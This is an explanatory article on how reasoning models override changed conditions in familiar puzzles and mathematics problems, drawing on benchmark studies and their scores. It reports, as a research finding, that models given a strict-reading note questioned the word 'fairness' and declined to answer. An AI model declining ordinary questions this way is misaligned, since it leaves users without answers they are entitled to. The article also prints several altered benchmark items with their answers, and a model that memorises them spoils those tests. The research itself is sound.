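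A correct answer can also hide interference from the original puzzle. o1 answered the trivial chameleon puzzle correctly, but it worked through remainders as in the original proof and never mentioned the simple pairing. It found that the remainders didn't rule out all the chameleons ending up the same colour, and concluded that this was possible. That doesn't follow, since something else might have prevented it.

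### Changing one condition in a mathematics problem

To test whether models trained to reason are more prone than ordinary ones to answer an altered problem as if it were the original, Jang and colleagues built 84 mathematics items and 80 puzzles. The mathematics items came from 90 problems from AIME, an American competition, and 130 of the hardest problems in the MATH500 collection. GPT-4o-mini proposed five unusual changes to each problem, 1,100 in all, and o4-mini filtered the results for consistency, solvability and a solution different from the original. A person with mathematical training then checked the remaining versions, which left 34 AIME and 50 MATH500 items.

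One example given to GPT-4o-mini asks for the largest integer below $(\sqrt{7}+\sqrt{5})^6$, with the added condition that each square root is rounded down first. This makes the expression $(2+2)^6 = 4{,}096$, so the answer is 4,095. Without the condition, the usual solution is to expand the expression, which gives 13,535.

The puzzles are variations on ten classics. In one, the solver must measure three gallons with jugs of two, three, four and five gallons, and only has to fill the three-gallon jug. In another, the full hotel of the infinite hotel paradox becomes an infinite car park with some empty spaces.

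To separate overriding a condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini compare the first 15 paragraphs of each response with the correct solution. If any of the steps resembled it, the response counted as having understood the condition. Their main score is the share of right answers among those responses. If 12 of 16 responses pass the check and six of the 12 are right, the score is 50%. These are the scores for five pairs, without and with extended reasoning:

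| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

Apart from the DeepSeek pair, each row compares one model with its reasoning mode off and on. Reasoning lowered every score in the table. Both Qwen models lost about half their score on the puzzles, while Gemini lost almost nothing. The mathematics scores have margins of error of roughly five to eight points, so the small differences there mean little.

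The check on understanding is weak. A response can include one step that resembles the correct solution without accounting for the changed condition, and the check doesn't test whether the model can finish the problem. It also rejects some responses that do account for the change. The published figures imply that about a quarter of o4-mini's correct answers to the puzzles failed the check. Some comparisons reverse without this filter. On plain accuracy, QwQ-32B solved 38% of the puzzles, against 30% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model it was paired with.

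Some of the answer keys are wrong too. One altered problem asks for every $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2.$$

The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 loses the mark. Another uses each digit from 1 to 9 once, with $a$ to $f$ consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc - def)/(ghi)$. The key gives 1/36, but a smaller value is possible:

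$$\frac{1 \times 5 \times 6 - 2 \times 3 \times 4}{7 \times 8 \times 9} = \frac{6}{504} = \frac{1}{84}.$$

Such mistakes could penalise the more careful solver, which may often be the reasoning model. But they do not explain the puzzle results well, where the answers are simple and the losses are largest.

### How the condition gets lost

Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which a model's written reasoning departs from the stated condition. In *interpretation overload*, the model generates several readings of a clear sentence and settles on one that restores the usual problem, as with the infertile rabbits. In *input distrust*, it treats the user's wording as a typing or translation error. One prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (the classic puzzle of moving discs between pegs), but the model treated this as a mistake and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In *partial instruction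 attention*, the model follows only part of the instructions, usually the last or most prominent part.

They also measured how much of the reasoning matched the original problem. They compared the embedding of each paragraph of reasoning with those of the original and altered solutions. The *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution.

Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. In responses with wrong answers, later reasoning was more contaminated than earlier reasoning. This fits a gradual drift towards the familiar solution, but a model that chose the wrong method at the start would also write more and more paragraphs resembling that solution.

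### Does the model assume a typing error?

People often misquote famous puzzles, so a model given a nearly exact copy of one might reasonably infer that the odd word is a slip and answer the question the person meant to ask. Models sometimes reason this way. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) tested models on partly worked solutions to mathematics problems that contained planted errors. Some models called the error a typo, recalculated the value and reached the right answer. The same habit would lead to a wrong answer on a deliberately altered puzzle.

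If models make these mistakes because they take the altered wording for a typo, the discrepancy should appear in their reasoning, and a note that the wording is deliberate should fix the answer. If the familiar solution replaced the instructed one without any such assumption, the change may never appear in the reasoning, and the note should have little effect. The written reasoning alone can't show which explanation is right, because a model may assume a typo without writing so, or use the word "typo" to justify a solution it was already going to give. The Tower of Hanoi case looks like the latter, since nobody writes a whole sentence denying that a problem is the Tower of Hanoi by accident.

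In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a note using RoR-Bench, a benchmark of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level, and 57 pairs with images. Annotators altered each problem so that it looked almost the same but needed a different kind of solution. For example, in one original problem, two cars drive towards each other and the question is how many hours they take to meet. In the altered version, the question is the same but the cars drive apart, so the right answer is that they never meet.

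The note guaranteed that the problems were correct and told the model to follow their literal meaning. In another version, the researchers also showed the original problem with its solution as an example, which gave the model a chance to spot the difference. These are the percentages of right answers to the text problems:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with note | Altered, with note and original |
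|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86 | 30 | 41 | 49 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86 | 25 | 31 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81 | 27 | 37 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86 | 23 | 26 | 29 |

The note reduced the average gap between original and altered problems from 52 points to 47 across all the models. Mistaking the alterations for typos therefore seems to explain some of the errors, perhaps a fifth of the gap for o1, but not most of them. This estimate assumes that the models accepted the note and that it worked by ruling out a typo, but it may just have made them read more carefully. Comparing the note with a plain request to read carefully would help separate the two effects.

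The note brings a small improvement, but it can make ordinary answers worse. With it, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. Models became too strict about wording. When asked whether a game was fair, for instance, they questioned the definition of "fairness" and declined to answer.

Jang and colleagues added similar hints to Qwen3-32B's reasoning, stating that the problem contained no typing errors. Depending on the wording, the score rose from 33% to between 38% and 45% on altered AIME problems, and from 35% to between 38% and 47% on altered MATH500 problems. Scores on the original problems barely changed and remained much higher, at about 74 to 81% for AIME and 88 to 90% for MATH500.

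Errors on problems without a solution were even harder to correct. RoR-Bench has 32 such problems among its altered text problems, and the models usually made up an answer. o1 recognised only 14% of them as unsolvable. The note raised this to 27%, and adding another unsolvable problem as an example raised it to 41%. With the same help, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek R1 rose only from 3% to 11%. It is reasonable to guess that a problem that makes no sense contains a typing error, and GPT-4.5's large gain suggests that it could often recognise these problems once the prompt indicated that they might be unsolvable. Almost every textbook problem has a solution, so assuming that one exists may itself be a practised response.

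The benchmark has no versions in new settings like those used for the chameleons, so part of the gap that remains after the note could exist because the altered problems are harder. They depend on noticing a catch, which the originals often don't. Difficulty is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because the questions are simple and the scores are still low.

A better test would be to sort the wrong answers by whether the reasoning mentions the change, then rerun each group with the note. If the model assumed a typing error, the note should mostly fix answers that had mentioned one. If the note works equally well on answers that never mentioned the change, it more likely helps by making the model read the puzzle more closely.

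### When longer reasoning makes the error worse

Gema and colleagues tested how models answer a trivial question that looks like a famous paradox. In the birthday problem, 23 people in a room are enough to give a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. In their version, they mentioned "a room of n people" and the 50.7% chance, then asked for the number of rooms, which is one.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when the researchers asked them to reason for longer. The models often began by writing that the problem resembled a well-known paradox, then tried to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant mathematical sentences should make a question harder, but it raised o3's accuracy when the model had a set level of reasoning, apparently because the additions made the paradox less recognisable.

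Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions that aren't based on a famous puzzle. The researchers added irrelevant statistics to plainer questions, such as how many fruits someone has if they have an apple and an orange. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was almost perfect without reasoning, but fell to between 85 and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. When models chose how long to reason, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five distracting sentences fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest.

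That comparison ranks five responses to the same question by length, so differences in difficulty between questions can't explain its result. But an early error may itself make a response longer, because the model keeps trying to repair it. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the same ranking and found that, with misleading material in the prompt, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark tested. Without that material, longer reasoning helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others.

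Cutting the reasoning short is stronger evidence about cause, because the researchers set the length. Jang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-32B after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer at once. The percentages use the same score as before:

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME | Original AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 54 | 31 |
| 6,000 tokens | 44 | 52 |
| 10,000 tokens | 40 | 58 |
| No added limit | 33 | 75 |

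With more reasoning, Qwen3-32B got better at the original problems and worse at the altered ones. The altered problems tend to have shorter solutions, which explains why stopping the reasoning early did little harm on them, but not why it helped. The model must have been abandoning right answers that it could have given earlier. Limiting reasoning is not a general fix, because a user would have to know in advance whether a problem had been altered.

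The effect doesn't hold for every model. On the altered MATH500 problems, o4-mini's score rose from 39% at its lowest reasoning effort to 53% at its highest. Reasoning lets a model apply an unfamiliar rule step by step, which is probably why o1 did so well on rare ciphers. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* compares direct reasoning with reasoning that stops to check itself, and finds that checking helps on arithmetic with altered rules and hurts on factual questions. Models often chose the less suitable of the two styles. Making them begin with "Let" or "To" could change the length, structure and accuracy of the reasoning.

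Step-by-step reasoning can harm an answer through the same process that lets it help, because the model predicts each new step from everything written so far. Once the text names the birthday problem or starts a Fibonacci sequence, the familiar continuation becomes more likely. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of slipping into the familiar solution, and the model never corrects a slip. It then has an 82% chance of still following the stated condition after ten steps, but only a 13% chance after 100. If it also has an 8% chance of correcting the slip at each later step, its chance of following the stated condition levels off at 80%.

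In this simplified picture, the damage from long reasoning depends mainly on how often the model recovers. *Fragile Thoughts* shows that some models can recover from a planted arithmetic error. A slip towards a famous solution may be harder to notice, because every later step looks like a correct solution the model has seen before. Researchers could measure this by inserting a paragraph from the original solution into otherwise sound reasoning about an altered puzzle, then counting how often the model returns to the altered condition.
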